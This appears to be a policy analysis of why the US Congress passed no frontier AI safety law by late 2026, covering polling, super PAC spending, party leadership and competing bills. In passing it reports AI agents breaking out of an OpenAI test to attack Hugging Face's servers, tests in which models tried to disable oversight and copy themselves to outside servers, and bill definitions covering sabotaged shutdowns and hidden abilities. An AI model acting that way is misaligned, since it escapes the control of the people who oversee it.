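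Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of one point, although it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Republican voters evidently did not turn against the company as the administration did, though many may not have heard of the dispute. A better opinion of OpenAI could make Republicans more willing to believe the company when it says a rule is unnecessary, though it does not necessarily make them oppose rules for it.

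Voters in the two parties also disagree about working with other countries. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This makes it harder to answer Republican worries about China with an international agreement.

However, 77% of Republicans in the ARI poll supported an agreement when the question described Trump negotiating face to face with China and forcing it to accept American rules. The question didn't mention any American concessions, which China would presumably want in return. Still, Republican voters' dislike of coordination may depend on who negotiates and whose rules apply.

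Trump's voters are divided over whether to regulate AI if doing so could help China get ahead. In a Politico poll, 54% of those who did not identify with his MAGA movement said they would make AI safe and well regulated even if China then developed it faster. MAGA voters were split, with 42% on each side. They may matter more to Republican members of Congress, because a president's committed supporters are more likely to vote in primaries. Even so, Swartz found that more Republicans supported strict AI rules than opposed them when told that China might take the lead.

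### Polls after Trump's September posts

Trump dismissed the fear of an AI takeover on 14 September. In the best poll taken afterwards, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 randomly sampled adults from 24 to 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. Most people in both parties said it was important for the government to keep AI under human control. Two-thirds of all adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

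About half of Republicans still disagreed with Trump on the pace of AI two weeks after his posts. The survey can't show whether that share was higher before the posts. Quinnipiac did ask in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers changed little. Those were national totals, so opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats could have cancelled out. The warnings from AI researchers also came between the two polls and may have offset any effect of Trump's posts.

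A poll that Politico published on 16 September suggests how Trump might keep his voters' support on AI even if they believe the danger is real. According to an excerpt quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to put a high priority on keeping America's lead.

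### Did voters care enough?

A member of Congress can safely ignore a view that most voters hold if few voters base their vote on it. This was probably true of AI for most of this period, but less so by November 2026, when 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*).

That figure overstates how much AI safety mattered. The question combined AI with data centres, and people object to data centres for reasons such as electricity prices. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also noted in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters named other factors, including corruption, the cost of living and the war in Iran. They support regulation but concluded that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear.

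Data centres had become the most pressing AI issue for many Republicans. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Republicans opposed to a new one in their area rose from 39% to 54% in about four months, a change too large to be chance. On election day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. A ballot measure decides a single issue, but voters choosing a member of Congress also weigh petrol prices, immigration and other issues. Strong feelings about AI can therefore decide a local measure without changing who represents the district.

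Neither party had much reason to think AI would win it votes, either. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. In the same poll, 42% thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29% thought Republicans would. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also found a Democratic advantage that month. But the other 29% in Quinnipiac's poll saw no difference between the parties on AI or had no opinion, compared with 9% on immigration.

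The Associated Press poll found even less confidence in the parties, with about four in ten adults trusting neither on AI. The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which probably pushed doubtful voters to choose a party. A Democratic lead among people pressed to choose gives the party little incentive to take on a difficult bill.

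Few voters think much about AI rules, so members of Congress could wait with little political risk. This is a weaker explanation of why they wanted to wait, because Congress regularly passes laws that few voters think about, and an obscure bill can even be easier to pass because nobody campaigns against it.

### Who paid for the campaigns?

Most AI campaign money in 2026 went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main networks each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

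Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to election filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

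Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The gift could still help the network pay for campaign advertisements by freeing up other donations.

The division also runs within OpenAI. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside the company, and that an OpenAI researcher was among the donors supporting candidates who favour regulation. Two newer groups attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from technology workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together is led by Democratic campaign veterans.

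Estimates of the total vary. Sataua cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using a different tracker, counted $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the pro-industry side and $44.4 million from groups favouring regulation. Larger figures usually include cryptocurrency money, which makes up most of the $250 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

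Announced sums are also a poor guide to spending. In April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, WYSU (2026) put the amount raised at a little over $75 million. The larger figure may have included pledges, which can fall through, as Brockman's second gift did. The Next Web (2026) reported that another pro-industry group, Innovation Council Action, had pledged around $100 million.

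### What the money bought

The networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

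Leading the Future became much more cautious afterwards. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million in the bank. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sataua's list of the closest contests includes these:

| Race | Leading the Future backed | Public First backed | Winner |
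|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R), $4.8 million | | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R), $590,000 | | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (R) | | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D), $260,000 | Scott Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz |
| Nebraska, Senate | | Pete Ricketts (R), $274,000 | Ricketts |

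Public First also backed four Democrats who won, in California, Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and three more Republicans who lost, in Texas and Alabama. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed 10 candidates between them, and all 10 lost, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed.

A candidate's party predicts the election results better than their backers do, so the results are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First supported candidates from both parties, but its Democrats won and nearly all its Republicans lost. In Florida, where the two networks opposed each other directly, the industry's candidate, a Democrat, won. Guardrails Alliance's defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is harder to attribute to the national swing, but it is only one race.

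Spending by other groups makes individual results even harder to interpret. A crypto committee spent almost $13.5 million against Ricketts's opponent, about 50 times what Public First spent for Ricketts. In South Carolina, the AI industry's support may have hurt Graham, whose opponent, Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Nobody can know how Graham would have done without that support in a year when Republicans were losing seats across the country.

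High win rates are also weak evidence of a committee's influence. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Committees can produce such records by spending small sums on candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

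### Can money explain the lack of a law?

Campaign money can influence Congress without deciding any election. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major aim of the spending was "sending a message to other candidates". A member who saw $8 million spent in New York might decide not to sponsor a testing bill, and that decision would not appear in election results. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who donates to candidates open to regulation, told Curi that he started giving because he feared politicians would be too frightened to speak.

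This can't be the whole explanation, because Congress also passed no frontier AI law in 2023 or 2024, before Leading the Future existed, though lobbying and ordinary donations could have had an effect in those years. After August 2025, members who supported regulation also had wealthy allies, who ended up spending more. The threat from the industry probably peaked before the New York primary. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

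Leading the Future also wanted Congress to act. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that it was important to set up the right regulatory structure "now and urgently". The group wanted a federal law that would override the states, but Congress passed neither that law nor the stricter ones. Money on both sides may have made a compromise harder by making it riskier to give way. The record fits this modest claim better than the claim that the industry bought inaction.

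### Deference to the president

Republican members have strong reasons not to oppose Trump. He can veto their bills and support their primary rivals. In September, Republican voters were much less enthusiastic about his handling of AI than about his performance as president, but a member who opposed him on AI would still face voters who like him in general.

Republicans' deference to Trump is hard to distinguish from agreement with him. Cruz and Scalise opposed heavy regulation for their own reasons, and would probably have done so under another president. The most useful cases are those where Trump's position was unclear or changed. In June 2025, when he said little in public about the state-law moratorium, Republicans felt free to fight one another over it. In May 2026, when he was considering government tests of AI models, about three-quarters of the Republican voters in the ARI poll supported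 the plan. Republican members of Congress would have risked little by joining him, but he postponed the order and then weakened it.

Republicans had another opportunity to support mandatory audits in September, when Trump endorsed outside audits in his accord with AI companies. If fear of Trump had been the main obstacle, more of them should have started proposing such audits. By early December, Maloy was the only Republican supporting any of the three new or revised frontier bills. The election and the recess took up most of that time, so it is too early to draw a firm conclusion, but this suggests that many Republicans were not simply waiting for Trump's permission.

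### Leaders' control of the agenda

Rules that voters support can't become law if congressional leaders never schedule a vote on them. Johnson kept AI safety bills off the House floor in September, and committee chairs could ignore them before that. The nearly unanimous votes on the state-law moratorium and the Take It Down Act probably matched what most voters wanted, but we can't infer from them how members would have voted on a testing law.

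House members can also bypass the Speaker and force a vote on a bill with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. If all 214 Democrats and the three Republicans who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act had signed, the petition would have needed only one more signature. The bill's three-year override of state laws was a bigger difficulty, because many Democrats opposed giving up state protections. The bills that leaders were blocking did not yet have a reliable majority.

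Politico reported in the spring that many Democrats also preferred to wait and see whether they would regain power in November before advancing AI legislation. Schumer wanted an AI law and controlled the Senate agenda in 2023 and 2024 but did not get one, so a sympathetic leader is not enough. However, Republicans held the House in those years, and public concern was less urgent than it became in 2026.

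Leaders also respond to the members who elect them. Kennedy's remark that his caucus had no appetite for AI legislation suggests that Thune withheld a vote at least partly because Republican senators did not want one. Democratic leaders will choose the House's bills from January. If the House still passes no AI safety bill in 2027, Republican control of the agenda will look like a much weaker explanation than it does now.

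## Which safety proposals win support in both parties?

Most of the detailed AI safety proposals that Democratic leaders can choose from in January have had sponsors from both parties. Those bills generally let a company release a model unless the company refuses to cooperate or the government finds a serious danger. Far fewer Republicans have backed a ban on superintelligence or a rule that companies must wait for official approval before releasing a model. No bill on catastrophic AI risk has come close to passing, and the one AI law that the House passed almost unanimously deals with intimate images.

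### What the bills would require

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025). It would cover any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Within 90 days, the Energy Department would have to set up a programme to test how likely such systems are to escape human control, deceive their operators or help an enemy build weapons. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Developers who refused or who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

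The bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests. But the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that covered licensing, and update it every year. It would also prepare options for preventing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

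Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that needed more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the technical means to shut those systems down. Serious incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

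Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, he could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime or pay up to $20 million a day.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in. However, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the break-in began in a test. OpenAI could have claimed this exemption, and the department could have replied that the agents were no longer within the test once they attacked another company's servers. The bill also might not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, because it applies only to companies that offer the technology to others.

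Obernolte and Trahan's proposal is longer and more complicated. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their 269-page June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In July they introduced its section on frontier models separately, as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

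- Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate.

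A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend it for 45 days, then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The bill defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

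The July bill would override state laws with no end date. The June draft set a three-year limit, which Roll Call was still reporting in September. But the July override covers less than the June one. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois among the override's targets.

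Thune and Klobuchar have not published their current bill. In 2023 they and four colleagues introduced a milder one. Thune's office presented it in *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023) as a way to encourage innovation and make the highest-impact uses of AI more transparent. The draft they negotiated with Cruz in 2026 was much stronger. According to Stan's summary of a Reuters report, developers would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court, and federal law would have overridden state AI laws.

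The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) still considered this bill the most likely route to a law that year. Less than three weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators would even introduce a bill before the election.

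The GAIN AI Act, a chip bill from Banks and Warren, has gone further than any of these. It would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and some other countries. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have a very different plan. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that their bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. The bill would also ban AI systems with certain warning signs such as the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions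 or help design weapons of mass destruction.

| Proposal and sponsors | Main duty | Agency | Penalty | State law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Take part in testing and supply code, data and weights | Energy Department | At least $1m a day | No override | In Senate committee since September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act: Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Be able to shut systems down; report incidents; obey emergency orders | Homeland Security | Up to $2m a day, or $20m for defying an order | Exempts companies' reports from public-records laws | In House committee |
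| FRONTIER Act, July text: Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) | Publish safety frameworks; undergo audits; report incidents | New office in the Commerce Department | Up to $1m a day, or $10m for defying an emergency order | Blocks new duties on developers in three areas | In House committee; Trahan has revised it without Obernolte |
| Senate draft: Thune, Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Disputed | Government could block a release | Overrides state AI laws | Unpublished; talks stalled in September |
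| GAIN AI Act: Banks (R), Warren (D) | Offer advanced chips to American buyers first | Commerce Department | Existing export-control penalties | No override | Passed the Senate in 2025; left out of the final defence law |
| Superintelligence ban: Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Build no superintelligence; get approval before releasing advanced AI | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | – | – | Announced in September 2026 |
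| Take It Down Act: Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request | Federal Trade Commission and prosecutors | Prison for publishers; civil penalties for platforms | No general override | Law since May 2025 |

### Which features attract both parties?

These are only a few bills, and most have one or two sponsors from each party. The sponsors also chose features that their partners would accept, so a feature that appears in several bipartisan bills may not be the reason they won support from both parties.

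Sponsors from both parties have been willing to let the government stop a model. Lieu and Moran would allow it after an incident, Obernolte and Trahan when a catastrophe is imminent, and the Senate negotiators when officials judge a model unsafe. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would bar a developer that refused testing from releasing its model. Under most of the bipartisan bills, officials would have to find a reason to intervene, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would bar a company from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it.

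Hawley's 2023 framework with Blumenthal relied on licences, but their 2025 bill would require testing instead and leave licensing as an option for later. Blackburn's draft framework takes much the same approach, with mandatory federal evaluations and fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that do not take part, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Republicans are more comfortable with licensing when the customer is in China, since exporters of advanced chips already need government permission for many sales.

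Naming a specific danger seems to help a proposal win votes more than it helps it find sponsors. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal wrote a broad list of dangers that includes damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. The Take It Down Act covers a single harm that every member could picture. The Senate passed it without objection in February 2025, and only Massie and Burlison voted against it in the House.

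Under the Take It Down Act, someone who publishes an adult's intimate image without consent can go to prison for up to two years. Free-speech groups warned that platforms would delete lawful material to meet the act's 48-hour removal deadline. Republicans evidently accept criminal penalties and new duties for technology companies in some cases. But the act also addressed a harm with identifiable victims, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the president supported it, so it is unclear from this one law how much of its majority came from its narrow subject.

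Proposals can attract Republican sponsors without relying on an existing agency. In March 2026 the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Yet in July three Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which includes a new under secretary and rule-making powers, and Maloy has since joined Beyer and Jacobs on a bill that would create a regulator able to block models. A new office inside the Commerce Department is also a much smaller step than a new cabinet department. Avoiding a new regulator may therefore matter more for getting Trump's signature than for finding Republican sponsors.

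Flexibility can also make a regulator more acceptable. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill for licensing verifiers to judge each company's safeguards rather than writing into law detailed technical standards that might soon be out of date. This could appeal to conservatives who expect officials to misunderstand the technology. Those who expect companies to capture their regulators might object that developers would hire and pay the verifiers, although the bill requires verifiers to prove that they are independent of the industry.

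A security purpose helps a proposal win Republican support but is not essential. Lieu and Moran's bill would give the shutdown power to Homeland Security, and its supporters talk about cyberattacks and weapons. But Moran talks about "stewardship", a word with religious overtones, and argues that AI should keep advancing under human control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that backs the bill, makes a commercial case, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Trahan wants AI safety kept out of the security agencies, so a purely military or intelligence programme could lose some Democratic support.

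State law has been the hardest issue on which to satisfy both parties. Trump's officials and much of the industry want preemption, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican, calling it a "non-starter". Some Democrats want a national standard, including Scott Peters of California, who prefers the FRONTIER Act to "a fifty-state patchwork". The July text looks like a reasonable compromise, because it would make rules on catastrophic risk national and leave child protection to the states. But it still reduced support for the bill among safety advocates and other Democrats, and when Trahan removed the override of stronger state laws in December, Obernolte did not immediately join her.

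Hawley and Lieu avoided the problem by writing bills that don't override state AI laws. This makes the bills easier for states' rights conservatives and Democrats to support, but gives companies that want one set of national rules little reason to lobby for them.

### One testing rule, run in different ways

If Congress wants developers to have their models tested before release, the objections will depend heavily on who runs the tests. So will what happens to a model that turns out, for example, to be very good at breaking into power networks.

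A new licensing agency could stop a company from releasing a model. Sanders and Casar favour the agency mainly because of this power, and Republicans who want limited government object to it mainly for the same reason. Conservative objections about delay, regulatory capture, China and censorship would also apply, and the White House opposes this kind of rule-making body.

Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test AI models. The department already runs laboratories that handle nuclear weapons secrets, so Congress would not have to create an agency. The bill gives officials no power to reject a model because of its opinions or its test results. The company would receive a report on the model's danger to power networks and could still release the model. Public knowledge of the results might deter the company, but much of the testing would be classified.

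*Review* (2025), from the security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, argued that the duty to provide information, backed by large fines, makes the programme a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. It also noted that the bill provides no new funding. That raises almost the opposite worry, since a programme without money might struggle to test models at all. A conservative focused on national security could also question whether the department should collect the weights of every leading American model, because this would give foreign spies a single, very valuable target.

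A voluntary programme like the one in Trump's June order largely avoids most conservative objections, because no company has to wait for permission and Congress does not have to create a regulator. But the company with the power-network model might decline the test, and a developer that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to do so. Casar, like Hawley and Blumenthal, objects to relying on the companies, saying that letting them make commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

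Congress could combine the designs. The Energy Department could test every covered model, and the government could delay a release only if it found one of a few dangers listed in the law. The power to delay could follow the FRONTIER Act, under which emergency orders expire and the Commerce Secretary has to justify them at a hearing if the company asks for one. Conservatives in focus groups were more open to particular measures than to regulation in general, so a short list of dangers might help win their support. It would not satisfy members who think any power to delay a release will eventually become a licensing requirement.

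### Would an acceptable law be too weak?

Safety advocates have good reason to worry that the proposals easiest to pass would not prevent the disasters they fear most. ControlAI supports the kill-switch bill, but Connor Leahy, its US executive director, said when Lieu introduced it that "more work is needed" on the risk of extinction. A shutdown order works only if the company can still carry it out. In supporting the bill, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cited controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers. These tests are a strong argument for acting, but they also show how a kill switch could fail, because turning off the original is not enough if a copy is already running elsewhere.

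The testing bills have gaps too. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and the July FRONTIER Act both use the 10²⁶ threshold, so neither would cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. That protects small companies from a regulator that wants more authority, but it suits the technology badly because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power.

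The FRONTIER Act's safety standard is also open to dispute. Verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This test is sensible for most products and stops officials from demanding zero risk, but it could allow a substantial chance of disaster if a model's expected benefits were enormous. Members who fear extinction would probably want a limit on risk that no amount of profit or medical progress could offset.

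Sanders and Casar argue against using testing as the main safeguard. If a company has built a system it cannot control, a test after training may come too late, because the system could escape during the test. The Hugging Face incident makes this more than a theoretical worry. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is "irresponsible" to let them build more advanced products.

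A ban has serious weaknesses of its own. Officials would have to decide which AI systems show the warning signs that the bill forbids. Chatbots can already deceive people in some circumstances, so a strict reading might cover products in use today. The bill would direct the new department to pursue international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wanted "a more measured approach", though he praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously.

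Supporters of a modest first law reply that the government needs to build the ability to regulate before it can regulate well. Under such a law, officials would gain experience of testing, companies would get used to reporting incidents, and independent verifiers would have a reason to hire experts. A later Congress could then write stronger rules based on what officials had learned. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued that incidents like the July break-in "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it "not perfect" and "only the first step", but said Congress needed a bill that could pass and get the president's signature.

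This reply is convincing only if Congress pays for the work. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill includes no money, while the June draft included $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that already tests models. Members might also treat a weak law as proof that they had dealt with the problem. The seven-year limit in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill makes this a little less likely, because Congress would have to reconsider the subject or let the programme end.

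A first law is easier to defend when it leaves stronger measures available. Hawley's and Lieu's bills mostly do, since states could keep regulating and Congress could add to either law. The July FRONTIER Act would provide more immediate oversight but rule out more alternatives. It would bar states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, and any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency procedure.

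Companies have a fair reason to want that last restriction. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models. A clear procedure with deadlines and a right to appeal would be better than improvisation for both the government and the companies. But a procedure that excludes every alternative needs to be strong enough to deal with unforeseen emergencies. Advocates therefore have a better reason to hold out for changes to the FRONTIER Act than to oppose Hawley's or Lieu's bill as too modest.

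### From two sponsors to 60 votes

A bill can have sponsors from both parties without wide support in either. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, showed no action on Hawley and Blumenthal's bill between its referral to Cruz's committee in September 2025 and June 2026. The two senators were still asking for a vote that autumn. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that the FRONTIER Act has gone to two House committees. Its three Republican sponsors were about 1% of House Republicans. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants to pass his bill before the new Congress meets, which leaves him only a few weeks.

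Even with their new majority, Senate Democrats will need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Hawley would presumably vote for his own bill. Kennedy might support a kill switch, since he proposed one in September, although he wanted the companies to control it. Either man could still vote against other measures.

Democrats may not all agree either. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Cantwell has opposed preemption when the federal standard is weak, while Klobuchar was negotiating a draft that included it. A compromise that brings in four Republicans could lose some Democrats, and it would then need one more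 Republican for each Democrat it lost.

In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election could lead to a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. That outcome would suit most Democrats, but Trump has repeatedly asked Congress for preemption and could veto a bill without it. To override a veto, supporters would need votes from at least 11 Republican senators, and so far only one has sponsored S. 2938.
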